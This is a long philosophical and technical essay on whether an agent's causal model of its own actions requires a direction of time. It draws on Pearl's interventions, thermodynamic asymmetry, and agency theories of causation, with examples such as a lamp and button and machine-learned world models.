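# Does an AI agent's causal model of its own actions require a temporal asymmetry?

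## What is a causal model of one's own actions, and what could "temporal asymmetry" mean?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some quantities depend on others, which predicts what would happen if someone changed one of them. Doctors use such models to predict what a drug would do for patients who do not yet take it. A planning agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, uses a causal model that includes its own actions among the quantities it can change. To decide whether to press a button, for example, it compares what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't.

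Models like this have a direction in time. The agent treats a press as a possible cause of what the lamp does next, but never of what it did a minute ago. The basic laws of physics, however, work equally well in both directions, with a small exception noted below. This tension is old, and Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, goes back to a 1913 article in which Bertrand Russell wanted the word "cause" removed from philosophy. It now matters in practice for machine learning, because engineers train agents that learn the effects of actions from recorded data, and those agents must get the direction from somewhere.

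### Graphs, factors and interventions

The standard notation owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and to the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with no loops in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A variable with no parents is exogenous, which means that something outside the model sets its value, and this value is assumed to be independent of the model's other inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and the connection, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put meat on the grill. The knob, the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are exogenous.

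Where chance comes in, the joint distribution over all the variables splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of vᵢ. On its own, this factorisation describes only correlations. In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) use "Bayesian network" for a graph that conveys only this, and "causal network" for one that also specifies how the distribution would change under an intervention. For two correlated variables A and B, P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) are the same distribution, so an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to A fit the data equally well. But if the arrows are read causally, intervening on A can change B only in the first graph.

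An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). To work out the consequences, one replaces the factor for X with the certainty that X = x and leaves every other factor unchanged. This removes the arrows into X from the graph. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, the meat comes out rare, but the knob doesn't move.

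The closest equivalent in machine learning is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, written P(next state | state, action). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on the term and proposes a much broader definition: any compressed model of how the physical world changes state. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a definition closer to the one needed here: a predictive model of agent and environment together, which can take a candidate sequence of actions as input. In either case, the model conditions on the action as an ordinary observed variable. Whether it can be read as do(action) depends on how the data were generated.

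### A lamp, a button and a habit

Let s be the state of a lamp before a step and s' its state after the step, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Let a = 1 if someone presses a button during the step and a = 0 if not. The button can only switch the lamp on, and nothing switches it off, so s' = 1 if s = 1 or a = 1. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off. Suppose the person at the button has a pointless habit of pressing it exactly when the lamp is already on. The causal graph then has arrows from s to s', from a to s' and, because of the habit, from s to a.

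Only two histories ever occur, each half the time. Either the lamp is off, nobody presses and it stays off, or the lamp is on, somebody presses and it stays on. Anyone who goes through the log and picks out the steps without a press will find the lamp off at the end of every one of them:

P(s' = 1 | a = 0) = 0

To find out what would happen if someone held the presser's hand back, delete the factor for the habit and keep the rest:

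P(s' = 1 | do(a = 0)) = P(s = 0) × P(s' = 1 | s = 0, a = 0) + P(s = 1) × P(s' = 1 | s = 1, a = 0) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

In the log, the missing press is a sign that the lamp was already off, not what turned it off. Pressing gives s' = 1 with certainty whether we observe the press or intervene to make it happen, so the button appears in the log to cause the whole difference between dark and light, when it causes only half.

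The same calculation works for the earlier state. P(s = 1 | a = 1) is 1, since the habit means the lamp was on whenever there is a press. But P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) is ½, and so is P(s = 1 | do(a = 0)). Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, calls this the difference between information and influence. A press carries information about s but has no influence on it. The calculation gives this result because the arrows run from s to a and from a to s'. Drawing them this way may beg the question, which the next section discusses.

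A world model conditions on the state as well as the action, which might seem to dispose of the problem. It disposes of half of it. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves that prediction from the recorded history and the action equals prediction under do(action) on certain conditions. Two of them matter here. Nothing outside the record may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the action in question must sometimes occur after that history (the usual name for this requirement is positivity). The lamp log has no hidden influence, because s is in it. It fails on positivity, because nobody ever leaves the button alone while the lamp is on, or presses it while the lamp is off. Four different rules therefore fit the log without a single error:

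| Rule a learner might settle on | Chance of light after do(a = 0) | Chance of light after do(a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Light if the lamp was on or there is a press (the true rule) | ½ | 1 |
| Light if the lamp was on; the button does nothing | ½ | ½ |
| Light if there is a press; the earlier state is irrelevant | 0 | 1 |
| Light only if the lamp was on and there is a press | 0 | ½ |

A million more steps under the same habit would not separate them, but a few slips would. If the presser breaks the habit one time in a hundred, some steps will have the lamp on and no press, and a learner that looks at s and a together can see that the lamp stays on. The cruder figure P(s' = 1 | a = 0), which ignores s, rises just from 0 to 0.01. It would reach ½ only if a coin toss decided every press, which would cut the arrow from s to a.

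Slips do not remove confounding when the common cause is missing from the record. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect, which makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If she intervenes on whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way.

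A problem very similar to the lamp habit occurs in robotics, where the training data often come from an expert who nearly always acts sensibly. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested for it by holding a state fixed, swapping in other actions and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in the kinds of state where the expert's behaviour was most clearly goal-directed, which the paper says suggests that the model had partly learned what the expert tends to bring about. Ordinary accuracy checks are a poor guard against this because, as *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out, a model can fit the logs while attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error will not reveal the mistake.

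MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat one's own decision as a variable like any other in a causal graph. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to run his sprinkler. His decision only has to be able to go either way within the model, so it can still be caused and predictable. Jones waters because watering makes the grass green, which can look like backward causation, with the later greenness producing the earlier watering. They resolve this by adding variables for the mechanisms. How grass in general responds to water influences Jones's watering policy, but the greenness of the grass this afternoon has no arrow back to the sprinkler this morning.

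### The physics that later sections need

Laws are time-reversal invariant if any history they permit is also permitted when run backwards. Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, explains this with a film of a baseball thrown straight up. The film shows the ball rising and slowing, and when played backwards it shows a ball falling and speeding up. Reversal flips the velocity in every frame but leaves the acceleration at 32 feet per second per second towards the ground. Newton's law of motion involves only force, mass and acceleration, so a viewer could not use it to work out which way the film is running. The exception is the weak interaction between certain subatomic particles, which can violate the symmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, these violations do not appear to be responsible for the one-way behaviour of heat.

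Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few large-scale variables and ignoring its microscopic detail. "The lamp is on" is a coarse-grained description that covers an enormous number of arrangements of electrons and air molecules. At this level, the lamp's rule can't be run backwards. If the lamp is on after a press, we can't tell from s' and a whether it was on before. Under Newton's laws, two different histories never lead to the same state, so in a Newtonian world the information about whether the lamp was on before would have to remain in the detail that the description leaves out.

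Boltzmann's entropy measures how much microscopic detail a coarse-grained description leaves out. Each such description M picks out a region of the space of all possible microscopic states of a system. If that region has volume |Γ_M|, the entropy is k log |Γ_M|, where k is a constant. Lukewarm water takes up a vastly larger region than an ice cube in hot water, so a system that starts in the smaller region will almost certainly move into the larger one, and the ice melts. But if the laws are reversible, the same reasoning applies to the past. Given only that an ice cube is half-melted now, it is overwhelmingly likely to have been *more* melted five minutes ago.

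Nobody believes that, so we need a further assumption that distinguishes the past from the future. Albert proposes that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy, which he calls the Past Hypothesis. Combined with the laws and a uniform probability over microscopic states, this implies that the ice cube very probably came out of a freezer. The result is an entropy gradient, with coarse-grained entropy lower in one direction of time than in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of physics John Earman thinks the hypothesis is not even coherent enough to be false, mainly because nobody can state it in the language of general relativity. The longer argument from low entropy in the past to actions that affect only the future comes later.

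### Four places for an asymmetry

Ebtekar and Hutter distinguish five "arrows of time": entropy rises, causes precede effects, records exist only of the past, natural selection adapts successive generations, and agents treat only the future as open to choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time* calls the question of which arrows explain which the "taxonomy problem". For an agent that learns, it is more useful to sort asymmetries by where they occur, which may be in the statistics of the environment, the physical working of the agent, the log order of its data, or the content of what it represents.

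The temporal asymmetry could be in the environment. The title question is then whether an agent could have a causal model of its actions in surroundings whose large-scale statistics looked the same forwards and backwards in time. There is some reason to doubt that it could. Rovelli observes that a stone dropped into a pond with no more energy than the random jostling of the water molecules would have no detectable effect. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) argues that a world with its entropy gradient reversed would contain no causation, rather than reversed causation, at least if a cause is something whose local alteration would alter the effect. On the paper's account, such local interventions would themselves turn that world back into an ordinary one.

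A different question is whether the machine that does the agent's sensing, storing and choosing must itself run along an entropy gradient. Rovelli treats this as a separate path from entropy to causation. A choice, described at the large scale, creates new information about which option was chosen, and he argues that the agent must give off heat to create it. The agent's hardware can differ from its world in this respect, since the rules of a computer game's simulated world could be perfectly reversible while the chip that runs them gets warm.

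Log order is the order in which states and actions are stored or fed to a learner, which may differ from the order in which they happened. For example, a learner can read a file of lamp steps from last to first without changing the order of the events it records. For log order, the question is whether a learner must receive its data in the order of events, or at least with labels that give that order. The section on data without time stamps discusses what happens when the lamp log is shuffled or reversed.

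The remaining question is about content, namely whether the model the agent ends up with must treat earlier and later states differently. The table of P(s' | s, a) for the lamp does so in a weak sense. It contains no clock and no symbol for "earlier", but a planner that uses it will only try to bring about values of s' and will take s as given. A model could also do so in a strong sense, by representing time explicitly with dates or with a general principle that the past is fixed. An agent might well manage with the weak kind.

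In the cases of the environment and the machine, the agent may need an asymmetry to *exist*, which is different from needing to *represent* one. The title question does not distinguish the two. Ismael compares agents to the turbine in a hydroelectric dam, which turns the way the water flows and is there to exploit the flow. The turbine does this without representing the river, and an agent could likewise depend on the entropy gradient without representing it. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), which models an agent's time as only the internal ordering of its accumulating memory records, even speculates that no agent could work out from its own learning which way the global arrow of time points.

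A causal model can also represent a direction that the physical process lacks. When two particles collide without friction, nothing in the collision marks one pair of velocities as the cause and the other as the effect. People still call the later pair the effect, and in Rovelli's view they supply that direction themselves.

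## Is a direction of time built into the definition of an intervention?

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, thought that physics contained only equations. Among bodies that attract each other by gravity, he wrote, nothing counts as a cause or an effect, and "there is merely a formula". Given the positions and velocities at one instant, the formula gives the positions at any other instant, earlier or later. The future therefore "determines" the past in the same sense that the past determines the future, since each is a mathematical function of the other.

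In reply to the objection that a death can have many causes while a given cause has only one effect, Russell argued that this difference comes from describing the death vaguely and the cause precisely. If we describe the cause only as "a dose of arsenic" and the effect as the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects.

He was just as dismissive of the idea that our wishes can change the future but not the past. He called it a tautology, because people define an effect as something that comes after its cause. In another sense the past does depend on our wishes, since the past produced them, and they could have been different only if it had been different. In the example of the presser with the pointless habit, it is true that the lamp would already have been off if there had been no press, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to press.

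Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, built her reply on this kind of uselessness. She had a letter from an insurance company for college teachers, which pointed out that its customers lived longer than other people's customers and admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. She also described canal builders in Central America who found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not. They would have been right about this whatever their theories or wishes. Cartwright agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causes from laws about what goes with what, but concluded that we need causal laws as well, because without them nothing separates the oil from the blankets. (Russell himself later grew more accepting of causal terms in science, according to PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism*.)

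Cartwright's test is that C causes E if C makes E more probable in every situation that holds the other causal factors for E fixed. The test doesn't refer to time, and raising a probability is symmetric, since if C makes E more probable, E makes C more probable under the same conditions. The asymmetry comes from the list of factors to hold fixed, which includes the other causes of E but excludes anything C brings about. Drawing up this list requires already knowing which way some causal relations run. Cartwright admits that the test is therefore not an analysis of causation, because it uses the notion of causation to define causation.

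### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward has tried to state exactly what a clean test of a strategy involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives his conditions. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and some process I sets X. In the lamp example, X could be the press, Y the later state of the lamp, and I a coin toss that decides whether anyone presses. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

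1. I is the only cause of X. The coin must replace the habit completely.
2. I does not affect Y except through X. A useless drug can fail here, because being given a pill may help patients even if the drug does nothing.
3. Nothing that affects Y by another route causes I. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle by hand, the needle will go on predicting storms.
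4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

None of the four conditions mentions time. The direction comes from the word "cause", most clearly in the condition about leaving the other causes of Y alone. The lamp's earlier state is one of the causes of its later state, so the coin toss must not disturb it. This restriction on changing the past follows only if we have already listed the earlier state as a cause of the later one. Someone who listed them the other way round, and asked whether pressing affects the *earlier* state, would obey the same condition by holding the later state fixed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward accepts that an asymmetry is "in a sense built into" his conditions.

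He also accepts that they cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. He argues that a tester need not know in advance whether X causes Y, only some other causal facts, such as what caused I. That seems right, and it explains how experiments can teach us anything. But it doesn't help much with the direction of time, because the experimenter gets the direction of the link between press and lamp by assuming the directions of other links, such as the one from coin to press.

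### Pearl's surgery and the choice of inputs

Pearl's operation of deleting a factor needs no coin, or any other process that does the setting. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the epilogue to his book *Causality*, illustrates it with a circuit that has two parts. A multiplier doubles X to produce Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to produce Z:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

To find out what happens if someone forces Y to be 0, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 0. Then Z is 1 and X is unchanged. But the same two equations can also be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which describe a circuit whose signals run the other way. Replacing Y = Z − 1 with Y = 0 makes X equal to 0 and leaves Z free to take any value. The two versions allow the same undisturbed states of the circuit but give different results when someone interferes. If we combine the equations further, we get constraints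 such as 2X − 2Y + Z = 1. No equation is then the equation *for* Y, so we can't tell which one to replace.

So surgery requires an order, in which some variables are inputs and each of the others has its own equation in terms of variables that come before it. This order doesn't depend on timing, since the circuit diagram would be the same even if the signals took an hour to arrive. Woodward sees this as a weakness. If intervening only means plugging in a value and calculating what follows from it, we could plug in the present state of the universe and calculate an earlier one, but presumably nobody would say that the present had caused the past.

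Pearl argues that the order comes from choosing which part of the universe to model. He imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world, described by all the equations of physics together. Pearl grants that a model of the whole universe would contain no causes, because nothing outside it could intervene. But scientists nearly always study a piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. That choice, he says, "creates asymmetry in the way we look at things", and this asymmetry lets us speak of cause and effect.

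Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand. If we study only the object end, the movement of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we study only the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move, which Pearl calls precisely the opposite direction. The hand and the light swap roles, but the cause still comes first in both cases, and the two are successive links in a single chain that runs forward in time. The drawing supports the claim that our choice of system decides what counts as a cause, but it gives no example of a choice that puts the effect first.

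### Cutting a variable's ties to its future

Ismael points out that the interventionist framework is symmetric in time. Experimenters normally cut a variable's ties to its past causes and look for later changes. In principle, they could just as easily cut its ties to the future, hold later variables fixed and ask what would have to change earlier. People occasionally reason this way. In an example from Rovelli, a light is on and you tell me that you have just switched it on. I conclude that if you hadn't, we must have left it on when we last went out.

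This reversed surgery can fail for the lamp from the previous section, because the lamp's rule can't be run backwards. If we hold the later state fixed at "off" and suppose that somebody pressed the button, no earlier state is consistent with the rule. The surgery works if we replace the button with a toggle, which turns the lamp off if it was on and on if it was off. If we hold the earlier state fixed at "off", pressing makes the later state "on" when it would have been "off". If we instead hold the later state fixed at "on", pressing makes the *earlier* state "off" when it would have been "on". The toggle's rule is the same in both directions, since the two states differ if there is a press and match if there isn't.

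In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) makes the same argument about two colliding balls. For example, one ball might roll at 3 metres per second into a stationary ball of equal mass. If no energy is lost, the first ball stops and the second rolls away at 3 metres per second. What difference did the collision make to the second ball?

Suppose an object has velocity 0 before a collision and 3 after it. If we hold the earlier velocity fixed, the object would have stayed where it was without the collision, so the collision changed its later velocity from 0 to 3. If we hold the later velocity fixed instead, the object would have been moving at 3 all along without the collision, so the collision changed its earlier velocity from 3 to 0. Newton's laws permit both histories without a collision. Rovelli thinks we prefer the first answer because we can remember the earlier velocity and cannot influence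 it. He adds that it would be a mistake to stop there, since the direction would then depend on agents like us, and our own direction would still need explaining.

Ismael calls Pearl's account incomplete in a misleading way. The backward effects of an intervention exactly mirror its forward effects, she argues, only so long as we do not also assume that entropy was low in the past. (A stone dropped into a pond, unlike a colliding ball, gives very different answers in the two directions, and entropy is Rovelli's explanation too.)

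### A lopsided rule

Some invertible rules look less even-handed than the toggle. Rovelli describes one in a footnote. It turns a pair of numbers (A, B) into a new pair (C, D):

C = A, D = A + B

We can recover the old pair from the new one, because A = C and B = D − C. In the forward direction, changing A while holding B fixed changes D. In the backward direction, changing D while holding C fixed changes B but not A. A and D are therefore connected in only one direction, so it looks as if a law could determine which way causation runs between two variables.

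Rovelli answers that this does not happen in classical or quantum mechanics, because the rule, though invertible, is not time-reversal invariant. Applying the rule repeatedly to (1, 1) gives (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4). In the reversed sequence the second number falls, which never happens under the rule while the first number is 1.

This answer is too quick, at least for classical mechanics. Let A be the velocity of a freely rolling ball and B its position. One second later the velocity is still A and the position is A + B, which is Rovelli's rule. Yet Newton's laws also permit the reverse motion, in which the ball has velocity −1 and goes from 4 to 3 to 2. The connection is still lopsided, because the earlier velocity affects the later position, but changing the later position while holding the later velocity fixed does not change the earlier velocity.

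It has a time-reversed counterpart, however. With the later position fixed, changing the later velocity changes the earlier position, while the earlier position has no effect on the later velocity. In both directions of time, velocity affects position, but position does not affect velocity. Rovelli's conclusion that the laws pick out no direction of time therefore still holds, though for a slightly different reason from the one he gives.

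### What the definition leaves to the world

If the formalism allows arrows that point backwards in time, someone might want to use one to represent a cause that comes after its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes the underlying idea that causes happen to come before their effects but need not. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (Norsen and Price, 2021) discusses a serious proposal of this kind in quantum physics, where a particle's properties might depend on how an experimenter later chooses to measure it. Price, who defends the proposal, points out that the experimenter's choice can still be exogenous in the ordinary sense, because it comes from outside the model even though its arrow points to something earlier.

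He does need one restriction, taken from the philosopher Michael Dummett, that nobody can find out the earlier property before making the choice. The toggle lamp shows why. Suppose we treat the later state as fixed at "on", but the agent looks at the lamp first and presses exactly when it is on. The lamp then ends up off every time, so the later state could not have been fixed at "on". An agent that sees the lamp before acting therefore cannot succeed in a plan to change the earlier state it has just seen.

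Pearl's causal models also provide a check that does not depend on what the agent sees. Each equation must stand for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. This requirement limits the choice of inputs more than his remarks about carving up the universe suggest. In the original lamp and button example, under the presser's habit, a lamp that is on after a press was always on before it. If a coin decides whether to press, the lamp was on before only half the time. The backward rule has changed although nobody touched the lamp, while the forward rule has not.

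The toggle's backward rule still holds, but the later state cannot be treated as an exogenous input because it depends on the presser's behaviour. The lamp always ends up off under the habit, and ends up on half the time under the coin. Switching from one to the other does not affect the starting state. This is a better reason for the arrows in the previous section's lamp graph than the fact that they were drawn that way.

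This reason comes from facts about lamps and people, however, not from the definition of an intervention. The definition requires some inputs and an order in which everything else follows from them. Late inputs would satisfy it as well as early ones if the mechanisms stayed the same. As it happens, whoever sets up the lamp does not adjust it to what the presser will do later, whereas the lamp's final state does reflect what the presser did. Woodward's *Flagpoles anyone?* discusses machine-learning methods that infer causal direction from this kind of independence. The formalism does not explain why the independence is found at the early end. Woodward takes causal relations to be independent of agents, while Price thinks agency is part of what causation is. Van Aken (2018) tried to settle this disagreement, by then more than a decade old, in *Causal Interactionism*.

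## Does the direction come from the standpoint of an agent that deliberates?

The definition of an intervention doesn't specify which end of a process supplies the inputs, so perhaps whoever intervenes determines it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested something like this in 1929. He asked what it means to think of the past as settled, given that present events are plainly evidence about past ones. His answer, which Price quotes at length in *The practical arrow* (2024), is that any choice we might now make is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event".

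The words "for us" matter because, to other people or to ourselves later on, the same choice can be a sign of the past. If you pick up an umbrella, your neighbour may infer that you have heard a forecast, but you can't infer this from your choice while you are still making it. Ramsey thought the general difference between cause and effect came from this situation, in which we start from a possible action and trace what would follow.

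Peter Menzies and Huw Price turned the idea into a theory in their 1993 paper *Causation as a Secondary Quality*. It uses "agent probabilities", the probabilities someone assigns when she treats an event as her own free act. On this theory, B is an effect of A if the correlation between them survives when an agent controls A. In the lamp example, an observer who knows the presser's habit can be sure from a press that the lamp was already on, but someone who takes over the button without looking at the lamp learns nothing from her own press about whether it was on. The calculation with do(a = 1) gave the same answer, but Menzies and Price want to derive it from the agent's point of view, without first drawing any causal arrows.

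The "secondary quality" in the title is colour. On the view of colour they had in mind, we can't say what red is without mentioning how things look to creatures with eyes like ours. Similarly, they held that we can't say what a cause is without mentioning what agents can do. Price still maintains that four common objections to the theory are no stronger than the parallel objections to that view of colour, which have familiar answers.

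A common objection is that the theory is circular, because controlling something is a way of causing it. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation* (2009), reply that we can describe deliberation in terms of belief alone. Someone deciding whether to press might believe "either I won't press or the lamp will be on", without yet believing either half, and take the first half to be up to her. We have many such beliefs whose second half is about the future, and hardly any whose second half is about the past. We can state this asymmetry in time without using causal words.

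Defining a cause as something that comes before its effect, as David Hume did, doesn't explain this asymmetry either. Suppose a lottery draw took place yesterday and the organisers haven't announced the result. It would be absurd to do something today to make it more likely that our ticket won. Price and Weslake point out that reserving the word "effect" for later events doesn't explain why. If some present action did guarantee a win yesterday, it wouldn't matter whether we called the win an effect.

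### A doughnut and a childhood

Price explains the asymmetry using characters from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, in which Damiel, an angel who watches over Berlin, falls in love with a trapeze artist. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut. If Damiel doesn't know where she grew up, he can sensibly hope that she picks that doughnut, because it would be a sign that she grew up there. She can't sensibly pick it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she spent her childhood, because a doughnut chosen for that reason would no longer be a sign of where she grew up.

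Price then tests the correlation by having an agent produce each event in turn. If an agent chooses to raise a child in Berlin, the craving for doughnuts still turns up years later, so the childhood causes the craving. If an experimenter instead induces the craving directly in an adult, the experimenter's action comes just before the craving, and there is no longer any reason to expect a Berlin childhood before that. The correlation breaks, so the craving does not cause the childhood. In both cases the agent's choice comes before the event it produces, and on Price's account the direction comes from this order.

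Price and Weslake have a similar example about a silver medallion on a beach. If it is inscribed "CG 1753", the beach may be the last resting place of Captain Greybeard. A small present detail can therefore be tied to a large difference in the past, as well as in the future. But if the finder has just engraved the letters herself, they are not evidence about the captain. An act that we think of as chosen has deliberation immediately before it, and this changes what the act is evidence for about the past. They add that no such restriction applies to the future.

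Deliberation breaks some links to the future as well. Cheryl, who has the potassium deficiency, is more likely to get a migraine after eating a banana, but this correlation disappears when she intervenes on whether she eats one. A forged inscription may likewise fail a later laboratory test that an old one would pass. The links that break are those that run through the past. Price's explanation requires that many other links to the future survive, which depends on the world as well as on the agent.

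### Why the decision comes last

Deliberation also has a history of its own, which might seem to restore the link to the past. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, follows Price in holding that deliberation undermines evidence about the past, and tries to say exactly when. The version in her later paper *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* is that A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper if it meets three conditions:

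1. Deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
2. The agent's evidence leaves open which option she will decide on.
3. Her evidence leaves open whether B is the case.

Her example is a woman called Tamsin, who usually takes an umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision to take it is good evidence of rain, but taking it should not count as a cause of rain. If Tamsin has seen the rain, her evidence already settles whether it is raining, and the third condition fails. If she hasn't, her decision has no reliable connection with the weather, and even her housemate Tod would learn nothing about it from watching her. Staying dry is different, because her decision can be good evidence that she will stay dry even when she is unsure whether she will.

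A harder case involves an imaginary gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Gina wonders whether to give up smoking so as not to have the gene. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, her desire is already evidence that she has it, and her decision adds no further evidence. She may as well smoke if she wants to. This argument requires Gina's desire to count as part of her evidence, but people are often wrong about what they want. Fernandes replies that the relevant evidence is whatever is available to Gina, whether or not she notices it. She concedes that such a demanding standard might make nearly all deliberation improper, but responds that we don't think people systematically ignore their evidence, and that a desire alone seldom settles what someone will do.

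The account does not cover Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor that is practically never wrong has already put a million dollars in a box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Your choice is evidence about the past even while you deliberate. Fernandes sets the case aside as unrealistic and adds that it may plausibly involve backward causation. The case is more realistic for a program, because a developer can run an exact copy first and arrange the environment to fit the result.

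Fernandes goes further than Price in explaining why deliberation comes before decision. We remember our past but have no similar access to our future. Someone who remembers deciding can no longer be uncertain what she decided, so she can't properly deliberate about it afterwards. If she has forgotten, she could deliberate, but her deliberation would bear on the earlier decision only if that decision had somehow been a record of the later deliberation, and Fernandes thinks there are no such records. The case of forgetting has practical relevance for software, because engineers can easily erase a program's memory of a decision. Fernandes explains why we remember only the past by appealing to Albert's argument about records, and through it to the Past Hypothesis.

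### Observers that never act

If the direction of causation comes from deliberating, a being that only watches shouldn't be able to discern it. Michael Dummett argued that it could, in a 1964 paper that Price quotes. He imagined intelligent trees that observe the world and talk to one another but can't intervene. If they lived in a world running backwards relative to their own sense of time, they would see a sapling shrink to a pip and an apple form around the pip. The apple would then roll along the ground, bounce a few times and leap onto a branch.

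Nothing about the scene just before the apple started to roll would explain why it rolled then, or in that direction. The trees could explain each event much better by what came after it. Dummett concluded that causal asymmetry is an objective feature of nature, which mere observers would notice. But he thought these observers would not have our concept of a cause, because we could acquire it only by starting from our own voluntary actions.

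Price's mere observers are angels who sit on the shoulders of Berliners and predict what they will do. He then supposes that an angel's presence sometimes upsets its Berliner, so that the angel's predictions undermine themselves. The angel is now part of the world it predicts, but it still doesn't choose anything. Finally, he imagines a mind that is related to its *own* body as the angel is to its Berliner, and calls it an IGNUS, for "information gathering but not utilising system". An IGNUS can work out that its body will leave footprints if it walks across a beach, but it can't decide to walk there in order to leave them, and Price says that control "isn't one of its words".

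Dummett and Price disagree less than these examples suggest, since Dummett grants his trees only a thin notion of cause, tied to explanation. Suppose an engineer trains a model only to predict video of the lamp and its habitual presser. If Dummett is right, the model could learn that some regularities are much easier to state in one direction of time, and if Price is right, it would have no use for the difference between a sign and a means. It would predict that the lamp is always dark after a step without a press, which would be correct as long as the habit lasted. A planner that relied on this prediction to make the lamp dark would leave the button alone, and would fail half the time.

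Connecting a planner to the model therefore makes the mistake matter but does not correct it. The model could also avoid the mistake without acting, by watching someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to press. The probabilities in its video would then match the agent's. This counts against the idea that only agents can learn what actions do. An IGNUS may have no reason to care which correlations would survive an intervention, but it could still learn which ones would.

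### Creatures that remember our future

The best-known argument that causal direction depends on standpoint comes from Price's *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005, published in a book in 2007). Price suggests that there may be distant regions of the universe where entropy falls in the direction we call forwards in time. Intelligent creatures there would probably remember what we call the future. When they deliberated, they would take our future as given and ask what difference their actions made to our past. They would therefore think that causes ran from our future to our past, and Price holds that their perspective would be as valid as ours. In his view, the mere possibility of such creatures shows that causal direction is perspectival, like the difference between locals and foreigners.

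The toggle lamp, whose rule is the same in both directions of time, shows how this could work. Which state counts as fixed would depend only on which one the agent already knew. With the original lamp, however, an agent that knew the lamp would end up off couldn't press the button at all. So reversed agency requires suitable surroundings as well as reversed knowledge, which is a good reason for Price to put his creatures in a region where entropy increases toward what they regard as the future.

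The argument in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* that such a region would contain no causation rests on cases like opening an office window. The air molecules around the window would miss the collisions that keep entropy falling, and the disturbance would spread. But this case assumes an agent with our orientation in time, who applies the laws from the open window toward what we call the future. Price's creatures would trace the consequences in the other direction, where entropy rises after a disturbance just as it does for us. So the argument shows only that we couldn't act in their region without disrupting it, which leaves open whether they could.

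A different objection is that the creatures and we would not really disagree. In *Causation and Time Reversal*, Farr defends a reading on which running the world backwards leaves its causal relations unchanged. According to *The Fate of Causal Structure*, Farr relies partly on patterns of statistical independence, which generally hold in one direction and fail in the other. If such patterns determine the direction of causation, each region has its own causal direction, which visitors could discover. Anyone who watched through a telescope as apples leapt onto branches might well agree with Dummett's trees that explanations run the other way there. Price, however, needs two kinds of creature to look at the *same* events and draw the causal arrows differently, with equal justification.

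Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, grants that Price's creatures are possible. She compares them to the inhabitants of Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, where a different chemical looks, tastes and behaves like water. Most philosophers conclude that this chemical is not water, whatever the locals call it. Similarly, the creatures' "causes" may not be causes. She suggests that Price's insight survives in another form. Many physical relations hold between events, all equally real, and facts about us explain why we organise our lives around one of them. On this view, the truth of "the press lit the lamp" does not depend on who says it, unlike that of "the station is nearby".

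### Woodward's charge

Woodward objects that agency theories lead to "an undesirable kind of anthropomorphism or subjectivism" about causation. The worry is that there would be no causes if there were no people, or different causes if people were different. *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) sets out this worry and several replies. Woodward also finds it unclear what it means for us to "project" causation onto the world. He thinks that when we bring about B by bringing about A, we exploit a relationship that was there anyway.

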